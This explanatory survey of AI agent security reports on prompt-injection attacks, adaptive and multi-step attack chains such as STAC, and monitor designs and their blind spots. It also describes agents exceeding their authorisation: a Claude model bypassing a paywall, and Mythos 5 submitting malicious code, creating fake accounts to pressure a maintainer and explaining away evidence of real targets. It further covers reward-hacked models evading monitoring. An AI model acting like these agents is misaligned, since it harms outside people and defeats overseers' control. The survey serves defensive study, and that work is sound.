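A similar test suggests that an attack's success depends heavily on the scenario. Anthropic ran 110 browser scenarios ten times each, again with attacks developed on Opus 4.7. With safeguards off, 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1, and all 29 came from ten scenarios. If the attempts had been independent, 29 successes would have been spread over about 26 scenarios. The true limit for a new scenario in the Trajectory Labs test is therefore probably well above 0.4%, but below 4.1% because attempts at the same scenario don't all have the same outcome.

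Repeating each test scenario helps detect attacks that work only occasionally. Even ten attempts per scenario would miss an attack with a one in ten chance of success about 35% of the time.

Even so, the Claude models are very likely more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol against attacks of this kind. If they had been as vulnerable in auto mode as Sol was in Auto-review, the chance of seeing no successes would have been only 1.3%, even counting just 72 attempts.

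Clustering creates a risk for the company that pays invoices. Suppose a fraudster sends one text to a thousand similar agents, and the average success rate over all possible texts is 0.4%. The fraudster would steal four payments on average, but most texts would yield none and a few would yield hundreds. A fraudster who finds one of those few can keep using it until somebody notices.

### Attackers who keep trying

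An attacker whose first email fails can send another, and repeated attempts raise the chance of success. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of single attempts, 33.6% of the time within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%, so the model's failures clustered here too.

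Newer models do much better on tests of this type. In a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,804 attacks, the success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% with one attempt and 1.0% within fifteen. Against most models from other companies, the success rate within fifteen attempts was between 24% and 53%. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says that its latest models score too well on the commonly used robustness tests for those tests to show further progress. OpenAI responded by training a model to invent attacks.

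Attacks can succeed far more often when the attacker learns from the test itself. Gray Swan built an automated attacker, trained it on 40 coding scenarios, and gave it 200 attempts at each. Without safeguards, 91% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5, which had no failures in auto mode in the Trajectory Labs test. With software screening the tool results, 18% succeeded, including at least one in each of the 40 scenarios. This screening is only part of auto mode, so the comparison isn't exact. Anthropic also considers Gray Swan's test far easier for attackers than real life, where they don't know the target's setup and repeated attempts may give them away. The invoice fraudster could partly get around these obstacles by practising at home on a copy of a popular agent.

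Fable 5.1 did better in the same test, at 57% without screening and 13% with it. A filter meant to stop people using the model for hacking sent about 64% of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the run without screening, every successful attack came from Opus 4.8's answers and none from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Buyers who choose an agent because its model is robust should therefore check which model answers.

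OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Test results since then don't refute this, since fixed attacks have low success rates but attackers who adapt succeed much more often. That is a good reason to look for defences that still work when the model is fooled.

### Writing the plan before opening the mail

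In the ordinary loop, the model decides what to do next after reading each tool result. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes a different design, called plan-then-execute, in which the model writes its whole plan before any tool returns outside text. Software can check the finished plan against security rules before the first step, and it then carries out the plan without letting anything change it.

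The plan can be a short program with loops and conditions, so the agent doesn't need to know in advance how many invoices will arrive. For the manager's request it might look like this:

```
1  for message in unread_messages():
2      inv = extract(message, [order_no, total])    # quarantined model
3      order = look_up_order(inv.order_no)          # order system
4      account = account_on_file(order.supplier)    # supplier database
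5      if inv.total == order.amount_due:
6          pay(account, order.amount_due)
7      else:
8          report_to_manager(message)
```

Because the invoices vary in layout, a model still has to read them. Line 2 uses a second model with no tools for this, an arrangement known as the dual-LLM pattern. The planted sentence can mislead this quarantined model, but the model can return only an order number and a total. The planning model never sees the email and refers to the results by name, as `inv.total`, without reading them.

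When this program processes the fraudster's invoice, the planted sentence can't redirect the payment. Line 4 gets the account from the supplier database, so the €2,250 goes to the real supplier's account ending 3318.

### Tracking where data came from

A fixed plan doesn't help if it uses outside data in a dangerous place. Suppose the manager had added, "Use the new bank details if a supplier has sent any." The planner would then write a line that takes an account number from an email, and the fraudster's number would reach the payment tool without altering the plan.

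CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, addresses this by tracking where each piece of data came from. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains, one model writes the plan from the user's request, a quarantined model handles untrusted data, and a special interpreter runs the plan. The interpreter does the tracking and checks a set of security policies before every tool call. A company could require payee accounts to come from its supplier database. The account ending 7702 would be labeled as coming from an email, so the interpreter would refuse the payment, however convincing the email was.

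CaMeL can allow an agent to use its email tool but refuse a particular email because of what it contains. This is more precise than restricting which programs and networks the agent can reach. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who uses an agent's permission to send email to leak secrets in a plausible message. The same paper finds a weakness in CaMeL's interpreter, which runs a version of Python. Some of Python's features make it hard to analyse a plan in advance and to give strong guarantees about where information can flow.

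The labels also depend on accurate records. If someone had copied the fraudster's account number into the supplier database last month, the number would carry the database's label and pass the check.

### What these designs cost

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that, on AgentDojo, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks while keeping task performance comparable. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) reaches a similar view of an email assistant by reasoning about the design. If the assistant can write a sufficiently rich and flexible plan, the paper expects little loss of usefulness in most cases, since such an assistant shouldn't take new instructions from emails anyway.

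That condition is easier to meet for some jobs than for others. Paying invoices suits a fixed plan because the manager can describe the procedure before she sees any invoices. But if a supplier sent a link to a billing website instead of an attachment, the program above would probably just report the message, while an ordinary agent might open the link and find the invoice. A fixed plan should be more limiting in debugging, where each error message determines what to look at next. Since software engineering makes up nearly half of agents' work in Anthropic's sample, results on AgentDojo may understate how much a fixed plan would limit agents in their most common use.

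Agents that operate a computer through its screen are another hard case, because they can't locate a button until they see the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design by having the planner write a program with many branches for what the screen might show. A quarantined model then looks at each screenshot and reports which case applies. The program can locate a button both in the picture and by its text, and a separate check compares the evidence and stops the run if it detects an attack. This makes more tasks possible, but what the agent sees determines which branch it takes.

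### Attacks that remain

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (November 2026) defines these designs formally and states that, with a fixed plan, an injection can only make an answer wrong, not add a tool call. How much harm a wrong answer does depends on the question. If line 5 had asked the quarantined model whether the invoice matches the order, a planted sentence could have made it answer yes to an overcharge. The program instead asks for the total and compares the numbers itself, so a false total can at worst trigger payment of what the company owes.

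Free-text answers are harder to contain. Suppose the plan tells the quarantined model to draft a reply to a supplier, using the manager's private notes on what the company is willing to pay. An instruction in the supplier's email could make the draft quote the notes, and the agent would then send that draft as planned. The formal paper includes such a leak in a design without labels. With labels, a monitor can detect that the reply contains private data and block it.

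Even with labels, the plan can leak private data through its choice of branch. Suppose the quarantined model sees both the private notes and the supplier's email, and the plan sends a standard acceptance if the model answers 1 and a standard refusal if it answers 0. Neither letter contains private data, but an instruction planted in the email can make the model answer 1 exactly when the notes show that the company would pay more. The supplier then learns this from which letter arrives. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that labels miss this leak if they track data but ignore its influence on branches. Each reply reveals only a single yes or no, but a supplier could learn more by asking repeatedly.

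A tampered draft can also cause harm after it leaves the agent. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* warns that it could contain instructions to the user's coworkers or new injections. If a colleague's agent reads the draft and uses the ordinary loop, the planted text could influence that agent too, and it now arrives from a trusted address.

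## How obstacles lead agents beyond what they were asked to do

An agent can exceed its instructions even when no attacker is involved, often after a tool call fails. The model receives the failure as another tool result while the task is still unfinished, and chooses another action. Usually it picks a sensible retry or a permitted alternative, and an agent that gave up at every error would be little use. But the principal would have refused some of the other actions available to it.

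### From a refusal to another route

When the harness blocks a tool call, it adds only the word "refused" to the context. The word doesn't specify whether the refusal applies only to that call or to every way of achieving the same result.

Suppose the third message in the manager's mailbox contains a €640 invoice for 16 boxes of printer paper, and the agent finds no matching order in the order system. The manager asked it to pay only invoices that match orders, so it should leave this one unpaid and tell her. But if its login also lets it create orders, it could enter an order for 16 boxes and then pay the invoice, which now matches. Its final report could then accurately state that every invoice it paid matched an order.

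Agents are more likely to go beyond what they were asked to do when a task is impossible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises outside testers to confirm that every exercise has a solution, because agents often look for other ways to finish a task they can't complete as intended.

How often an agent oversteps depends on how readily it stops, as well as on how readily it breaks a rule. Suppose a task has no permitted solution. At each step the agent takes an out-of-scope action with probability w, stops or asks for help with probability s, and otherwise tries something permitted that doesn't work. If these chances stay constant, then:

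```
P(out-of-scope action before stopping) = w / (w + s)
```

With w at 1% and s at 4%, the agent eventually oversteps in 20% of runs. If its developer trains it to be more persistent and s falls to 2%, the figure rises to 33%, although w hasn't changed. I.e. persistence alone can make out-of-scope actions more common. (These numbers are invented, and a step limit would lower both results by ending some runs early.)

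### Overeagerness, mistakes and disregarded evidence

An agent that creates an order for the printer paper has understood the order system correctly but has done more than the manager asked. Researchers call this overeager action. An agent can also misunderstand its situation. For example, it might pay the invoice because it found a matching order in a copy of the order system that new staff practice on. This is an honest mistake if nothing shows that the system is a copy. But if every record is labeled "training data" and the model writes that somebody probably forgot to remove the label, it is disregarding evidence.

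| Failure | In the invoice run | What would probably prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager action | Creates an order so that the invoice matches | A clearer boundary, or a question to the manager |
| Honest mistake | Takes an unlabelled practice order for a real one | A label on the practice records |
| Disregard of evidence | Reads the label and explains it away | Different training, or software that blocks the payment |

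It is hard to tell from the reasoning whether the model made an honest mistake or disregarded evidence, because in both cases it may write that the order is real. A better test is to rerun the agent from the same point with clearer evidence in its context. If the agent was honestly mistaken, it should then stop.

### AuthorizationBench

Most safety tests for agents look for harmful outcomes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, instead counted out-of-scope actions, including harmless ones. Their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, describes each task with an authorisation contract:

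```
A = (I, C, O)

I = the principal's instruction
C = completion criteria (meeting any one of them completes the task)
O = out-of-scope actions (taking any one of them is a violation)
```

In one task, the principal asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. One agent posted sensitive code in a forum reply from the principal's account before reporting the correct fix. It completed the task but exceeded its authorisation, because nobody had asked it to post anything.

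The researchers collected 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions and turned each into a task. They made 242 more by varying the setting, the stakes and the source of pressure. Each of the 286 tasks contains something that pushes the agent towards an out-of-scope action. In 168 tasks the pressure is benign, such as a vague instruction or a permitted procedure that takes more steps than a shortcut. In the other 118 it is malicious, such as a planted command or a forged approval. The test environment never blocks the out-of-scope action, and the agent always has a permitted way to finish the task.

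Zhang and colleagues tested four models at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the records, and a person who labelled 100 of them agreed with 97 of its verdicts on scope. In one disagreement, an agent was supposed to send a booking agent the dates of some shows but also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. The person counted this as a violation, but Claude did not.

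Agents took an out-of-scope action in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in one configuration to 26.6% for GLM 5.3. Violations were about as common in runs where the agent completed the task, at 19.1%.

Some agents went beyond what they were asked to do and still didn't finish the task. In one task, the user asked for this quarter's target figure, which was in the agent's workspace. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the home directory outside the workspace, read a private finance file there, and kept going until it ran out of steps.

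| Comparison | Out-of-scope rate in the first group | Out-of-scope rate in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% | 19.1% |
| Out-of-scope action with or without direct harm (91 matched pairs of tasks) | 17.9% | 20.8% |
| Malicious or benign pressure (87 matched pairs of tasks) | 17.6% | 23.5% |
| Agent consulted the principal before finishing, or did not | 14.0% | 21.6% |

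Reasoning effort made no detectable difference overall. In particular combinations of model and harness, the rate fell by as much as 5.9 percentage points or rose by as much as 5.6, but none of these changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. By contrast, reasoning helped models ignore their own earlier errors in the arithmetic tests by Sinha and colleagues. Here, extra reasoning may help a model notice a boundary in some runs and find a way around it in others.

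The difference between harmful and harmless actions could also be due to chance. Still, 36.6% of all violations occurred in tasks where the out-of-scope action did no direct harm, so a test that measures only harm would miss them.

The gap between benign and malicious pressure was in the same direction for all four models and is unlikely to be due to chance. The result shows that resisting injection isn't enough to keep an agent within its instructions. Ordinary obstacles aren't necessarily more dangerous than attackers, though, because the planted commands were fixed in advance, and Gray Swan's tests suggest that attackers who adapt succeed far more often.

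### Why asking might not be the cause

Agents consulted the principal before finishing in 31.8% of runs, and those runs had about a third fewer violations. But consulting may not have caused the difference. Cautious models may both ask more and overstep less, and agents may ask mainly in tasks where the boundary is easy to see. After Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and domain, runs with a consultation still had 40% lower odds of a violation. That makes the first explanation less likely but doesn't address the second. A tester could find out whether asking reduces violations by making agents ask in a random half of runs.

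The principal in these tests was also unusually helpful, because it was another language model instructed to refuse any out-of-scope action the agent proposed. A real manager might be in a meeting, or might approve the new order for printer paper without reading the question properly. Zhang and colleagues therefore call for studies with real people before anyone treats the association as a benefit of asking.

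### What one run in five means

Zhang and colleagues found that agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of tasks, but they had built every task around a known kind of failure and added pressure to repeat it. Their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect a violation in one of them therefore seems too strong. If one in ten of a company's tasks were like these and the rest led to no violations, the company would see a violation in about 2% of its tasks.

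Other features of the benchmark lower the figure. The judge looked only for the out-of-scope actions listed in each contract, so an agent could take an unlisted, unauthorised action and still pass. Runs also ended after five minutes or 35 steps, which left little time for obstacles to accumulate.

A second benchmark, *SNARE* (2026), found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of benign tasks given to coding agents, nearly the same figure as AuthorizationBench. In one example, a user asked only to migrate an old database, and all four agents shown leaked the production credentials. The similarity between the two figures is probably a coincidence, because *SNARE* also generates scenarios meant to draw out the behaviour, and nobody has shown that the two benchmarks' scenarios are equally likely to do so.

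### Coding agents that tidy up too much

Coding agents can go too far when asked to tidy up files. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user casually asks an agent to clean up five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one is an old-looking backup that holds the only copy of the production passwords. A careful agent would delete the two rubbish files and ask about the rest. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five.

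The paper counts an action as overeager if the user didn't authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads sensitive data. To check that each scenario could separate careful agents from careless ones, the researchers scripted a cautious, a moderate and an overeager way of doing the task. They kept the scenario only if the overeager script set off every trap that the cautious one did and at least one more. This left 500 scenarios, which they used in about 7,500 runs with four coding agents and six models. They used fixed rules, not a language model, to decide whether an agent had set off a trap.

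Qu and colleagues used a separate set of 76 scenarios to test the effect of spelling out the limits in the prompt. Each scenario had two versions, identical except that one included a paragraph headed "Scope of consent". All these runs used Claude Code.

| Model in Claude Code | Overeager runs with the paragraph | Overeager runs without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
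| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

Qu and colleagues see this as a problem for testers, because a benchmark that states the limits measures whether an agent can follow a list rather than whether it can work out what the user would want. For users, the result is encouraging, because agents mostly kept to written limits. The size of the effect is uncertain, though, since the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6 when the researchers varied four other features of the scenarios at the same time.

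The choice of agent made a bigger difference than the choice of model. On the 500 scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, which tends to ask before it continues. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than the other agents, so its caution doesn't seem to have cost much. (Its figures leave out runs that timed out, which could flatter it.)

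Zhang and colleagues found much less variation, with rates between 18.1% and 19.7% across their three harnesses, one of which was OpenHands. They gave every harness the same task tools and left the out-of-scope route open, whereas Qu and colleagues compared products that handle permission differently. That may explain why the results differ, but the two studies also used different models and tasks.

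The overeagerness rates in *Overeager Coding Agents* are probably somewhat too high. A person reviewed 50 runs and found that about a quarter of those the rules had marked as overeager were fine. All these false positives came from one type of scenario, but that type was among the five biggest sources of overeager verdicts for most of the agents.

### Unintended actions on real websites

Benchmarks can't show whether agents behave this way outside a test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases from the company's own work with Claude in which they did. Anthropic sorts them into four categories:

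- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
- getting around limits in Claude's own tool for fetching web pages

In the last two cases, the agent met an obstacle and then tried another route. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* describes a case of this kind. Claude obtained vote totals from a dashboard that normally charges for its data, although no one had authorised it to avoid the fee. The totals were public information, and Claude did not read or change any voter registration records.

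Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies, and Anthropic notified each agency. The company judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the security incidents it had reported earlier in the year. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. These examples show that such actions happen on real systems, but we can't tell how often without a count of comparable runs.

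### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

In a more serious case in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, which was then its standard practice for such tests. Mythos 5 ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic includes in its general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

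UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that in the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The project did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs of the same exercise by several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI acknowledged that its design choices and settings had partly enabled the behaviour.

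The rate of 9 in 43 comes from one exercise, which asked for hacking and gave the model the means to do it. It is almost no help in estimating how often an invoice agent would create a false order. The exercise is still relevant to other agents because a model with a narrow goal took elaborate action against people who had nothing to do with the task.

AISI then rebuilt the situation as a simulation to find out why. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the exercise, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people, which is hard to explain as an honest mistake about the target. Models from other companies gave similar results, although the problem was most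 pronounced in Mythos 5.

### Telling mistakes from disregard

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security exercises. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic at first concluded that the models had mistaken real targets for simulated ones. In September 2026, after a closer study, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

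In the later study, researchers used the test described above. They restarted the models partway through the recorded runs, changed the evidence in the context, and checked whether the models still attacked.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's systems and the fictional target had the same name. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Its failure was therefore closer to an honest mistake about permission, though a reckless one, because the model almost never checked.

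Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Clearer signs that its environment was real made it acknowledge possible harm more often, but they did not meaningfully change what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same tool results one at a time, without the rest of the run. The fresh copies were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly, but something about the run led it not to. Its earlier statements about a simulation may have contributed, much as a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely, but the experiment doesn't separate their effect from the effect of having an unfinished task.

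A third model, which Anthropic uses only for research, shows how little a single good outcome proves. It stopped attacking as soon as it realised that its surroundings were real. When the researchers reran it from earlier points, it usually carried on. (The September study also disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.)

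Anthropic thinks the worst of this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack, but the cases in its October report suggest that milder versions occur there.

### What training can change

Training may be part of the cause. Developers improve agents by letting them attempt many practice tasks and rewarding success. If a practice task can't be solved honestly, but the software that grades it accepts a trick, the model earns a reward for finding a way around the obstacle. Such rewards would raise w and lower s in the formula above.

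Anthropic tested this by training a model on 80 real practice environments in which models could cheat. In later simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it repeatedly tried to evade monitoring so it could cheat. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. Because Anthropic deliberately used a bad mix of environments, the experiment shows that flawed practice tasks can cause such behaviour but doesn't measure how much they contributed to the incidents.

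Removing the flaws is slow. When Anthropic froze changes to its practice environments for about a month in spring 2026, it flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems ranging from cheating to broken tasks. Human reviewers had also wrongly dismissed some of the automatic warnings.

Even a perfect set of practice tasks might not stop a model from disregarding evidence. Anthropic's September study found no single root cause for this biased reasoning. Examples appeared in training records but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the tasks weren't directly rewarding it. Adding practice tasks meant to teach good conduct reduced it on a test that the model had not trained on.

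Newer models overstepped less often in a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models improved because of better training or because they noticed the test.

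The 30% could therefore be misleading in either direction. A model that attacks because it has correctly identified a simulation might hold back on the real internet, while one that behaves well because it suspects a test might do worse when it has no such suspicion. A model's statement can't settle which case applies, since Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation when it was attacking real systems.

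Better instructions can help in the meantime. Anthropic now asks testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claim that the model has no access. A claim can turn out to be false during the run, and the model then has to guess what else in its instructions is wrong. If the manager writes "you can't create orders" and the order system accepts a new order, the agent has learned only that she was wrong about the software. "Don't create orders" would still apply, but she would have to anticipate before the run that the agent might create one.

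## When each action is safe but the sequence is not

In the printer-paper example, the agent created an order and then paid the invoice that matched it. A company might want an agent to do either. If the agent's login has permission to create orders and the payment rule accepts any invoice with a matching order, software that checks the two calls separately will pass both. Together they are unsafe because the order exists only to justify the payment. Many companies guard against this among their staff by having one person place orders and another pay for them.

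Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, call this pattern safety drift. They define it roughly as follows:

```
safe(aₜ | immediate context) = true   for every step t = 1, ..., T
but the run (x, a₁, o₁, ..., a_T, o_T) breaks a safety rule
```

In safety drift, each action looks safe in its immediate context. A perfect checker with access to the full history would reject at least the action that completes the violation, but most checkers have access to much less, which is why safety drift is a problem.

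### Two harmful sequences

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why a program can't reach its database and to email the answer to an outside contractor. The agent opens the program's settings file, which contains the database password, and emails the contractor a summary with the settings pasted in. Opening the file was the obvious way to start, and the developer had asked for the email, but the contractor now has the password.

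The second example loses data instead of leaking it. A user asks an agent to save disk space, one request at a time.

| Tool call | Why it seems reasonable | Copies of the report left |
|---|---|---|
| Compress the report into an archive | Saves space and loses nothing | 2 |
| Delete the original report | The archive contains it | 1 |
| Delete all archives | They are usually old downloads | 0 |

The order matters here. If the agent had deleted the archives first, the same three calls would have left one copy.

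A checker that sees only the third call can't tell whether that call is safe. In some runs the archives are old downloads, and in others one of them holds the last copy of a report, but the call is identical. The checker must treat both the same way, so on calls like this its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. A better model wouldn't help, because the input doesn't show which case it is.

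The email is a little easier, since a checker that reads the message might recognise a password. It probably wouldn't recognise a sales figure as confidential without knowing which file the figure came from. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji et al., 2026) gives an example where even the full text of the last request reveals little. A user has an agent write one function that returns a delete command and another that returns the name of the top-level folder, then asks the agent to join the two outputs and run the result.

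### Predicting violations with SafetyDrift

Dhodapkar and Pishori built a monitor to predict violations. It summarises a run by the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules convert this summary into one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. An agent that has read a password is at "elevated", and it moves to "violated" if it then sends an email.

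From recorded runs, the researchers estimated a table P of the chances of moving from each level to each other level in one step. Multiplying the table by itself h times gives the chance of a violation within h steps:

```
P(violated within h steps | now at level i) = the entry of P^h in row i, column "violated"
```

Nobody can unsend an email, so a run that reaches the last level stays there. In this model, every agent that runs forever therefore ends up at that level. The recorded runs averaged about eight steps, so the chance of reaching it in the next few steps is more useful than the long-run result.

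The data came from 357 runs of 40 simulated tasks, with a Claude Sonnet model as the agent. (A check with 19 runs of the smaller Claude Haiku gave similar results.)

| Type of task | Runs | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Debugging | 67 | 2 |

The researchers fitted a separate table P for each type of task and tested the monitor on 72 runs that they had held back.

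| Monitor | Violating runs flagged | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Claude Haiku, seeing one action | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Haiku, also seeing the last three actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |

SafetyDrift also gave its warnings an average of 3.7 steps before the violation. The percentages correspond to flagging 36 of 38 violating runs and 4 of 34 safe ones. But a rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task, without watching the agent, would get the same score if the held-back runs had the same proportions as the full set. It would catch violations in all 20 communication runs and 16 of the 20 data-handling runs, and the other 4 would be false alarms. The monitor receives the type of task as an input, so it may have learned little beyond which types are risky.

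The definition of a violation is also broad. Dhodapkar and Pishori mostly labelled steps by which tool the agent used and how sensitive its files were, without examining what it sent. An agent that read customer records and then emailed a properly anonymised summary would count as a violator. They acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate for communication tasks. It may also have caused some of the Haiku monitors' correct answers to be marked wrong.

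### Attackers who plan the sequence

The agents in *SafetyDrift* reached violations while doing ordinary tasks. *STAC* (sequential tool attack chaining), by Li, He and colleagues (2025), stud ​ies users who plan such sequences deliberately, for example after taking over somebody's account. The archive example comes from that paper. Li and colleagues also cite a real precedent from Anthropic's account of an espionage campaign, whose operators split their aims into small, innocent-looking tasks.

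Language models automate the attack. One model plans a chain of two to six tool calls in which only the last does harm. A second runs the chain in a test environment and repairs calls that fail. A third writes an innocent-sounding request for each call except the last. These requests and calls form an invented chat history in which the agent has already cooperated. The attacker then gives this history to the real agent and has three turns to get it to make the final call.

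Li and colleagues tested the resulting 483 cases on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-32B, two Llama models and three Mistral models. On average, 80.0% of attacks succeeded on the first turn and 91.2% within three. The agents explicitly refused less than 4% of the time.

The researchers compared the full multi-step attack with a single request for the harmful action on 390 cases. The full attack worked 95.1% of the time and the single request 72.8%, so the earlier steps helped, but these agents would usually have taken the harmful action without them. GPT-4.1 both planned the attacks and judged whether they had worked, and the researchers list human checking as future work.

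Attacks succeeded less often with real file and browser tools, when the attacker could see only the tools' descriptions. On 32 tasks, the full method succeeded 35.5% of the time against GPT-4.1, compared with 12.5% for an attacker who improvised. These results are probably a better guide to what an outsider could achieve, although 32 tasks is a small sample.

Warnings in the agent's instructions did not protect well against multi-turn attacks. Telling GPT-4.1 to weigh harms against benefits before each call cut first-turn attack success from 87.4% to 58.6%, but by the third turn it had returned to 86.7%. Guidelines distilled from earlier attacks did somewhat better, with attack success at 78.1% after three turns. Attackers who knew the exact wording of the warning did 7 to 10 percentage points worse. They tended to argue with the warning instead of letting the conversation lead naturally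 to the last step, which made their requests look suspicious.

All eight models are now more than a year old. Dai and colleagues have since reported much better results for a defence that compresses the run so far into a short internal signal and feeds it to the model before each action. On three small open models, it cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks to below 8%, compared with 20% to 34% for the best competing defence. But it needs access to the model's internals, so a company that uses another firm's model over the internet couldn't add it. None of these results show how often the leading models of late 2026 would carry out such a chain.

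### Reading the whole run or following the data

The most direct remedy is to give the checker the full history. *SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang et al., 2026) does this for agents that carry out scientific research. Before each tool call, a language model judges the call together with all the earlier ones. This checker caught 78.8% of the dangerous sequences that a monitor that judged one step at a time had missed. The test used GPT-4o and three older open models. It consisted of risky tasks, so it didn't measure how often the checker would interrupt harmless work.

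A checker can have the full history and still use it poorly. The relevant evidence may be two steps out of a hundred, far apart, and harmless until combined. In *TRACE*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared two detectors on a benchmark of long conversations. MAGE updates a set of safety notes as the run proceeds, and its safety score fell from 78% to 55% as the text grew longer. TRACE compresses the complete record in one go, then judges the original text using the compressed version as a guide. Its score fell only from 79% to 76%. MAGE's score probably fell further because it takes notes before it is clear what will matter.

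TRACE's advantage comes from seeing how the run turned out, and by then the harm may be done. To prevent harm, software would have to repeat the judgement before every action, which gets expensive. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) to the record:

```
Checker sees only the new step:   100 × 1,000               =   100,000 tokens over 100 steps
Checker rereads the whole run:    (1 + 2 + ... + 100) × 1,000 = 5,050,000 tokens over 100 steps
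```

Rereading costs about 50 times as much here, and doubling the length of the run roughly quadruples the total cost. Reusing earlier computations would lower the total considerably, but a long run would still cost more per step than a short one.

Rules that track data avoid most of this overhead because they keep only a small running summary. In the first example, the rule only needs to record that the agent has read a password and require approval for any later email to an outsider. SafetyDrift works similarly, and its check takes under a thousandth of a millisecond, compared with about 600 milliseconds for a language model's judgement.

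The same rule would miss the second example, because deleting an archive doesn't send data anywhere. To catch that, somebody would have to write a different rule beforehand, such as never deleting the last copy of a file. A language model that reads the whole run could in principle detect a danger that no rule covers.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested general-purpose rules by replaying recorded runs through a monitor. Five rules flagged 71.8% of the STAC chains and 70.1% of the attacks that had succeeded against GPT-4o in AgentDojo, but also 29.3% of harmless runs. Most of the detection came from classifying some actions as risky, because the recordings rarely included the approvals and times that more precise rules need. The monitor raised an alarm before the harmful call in 52.4% of the successful attacks; in the rest, it could at most have helped with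 cleanup afterward.

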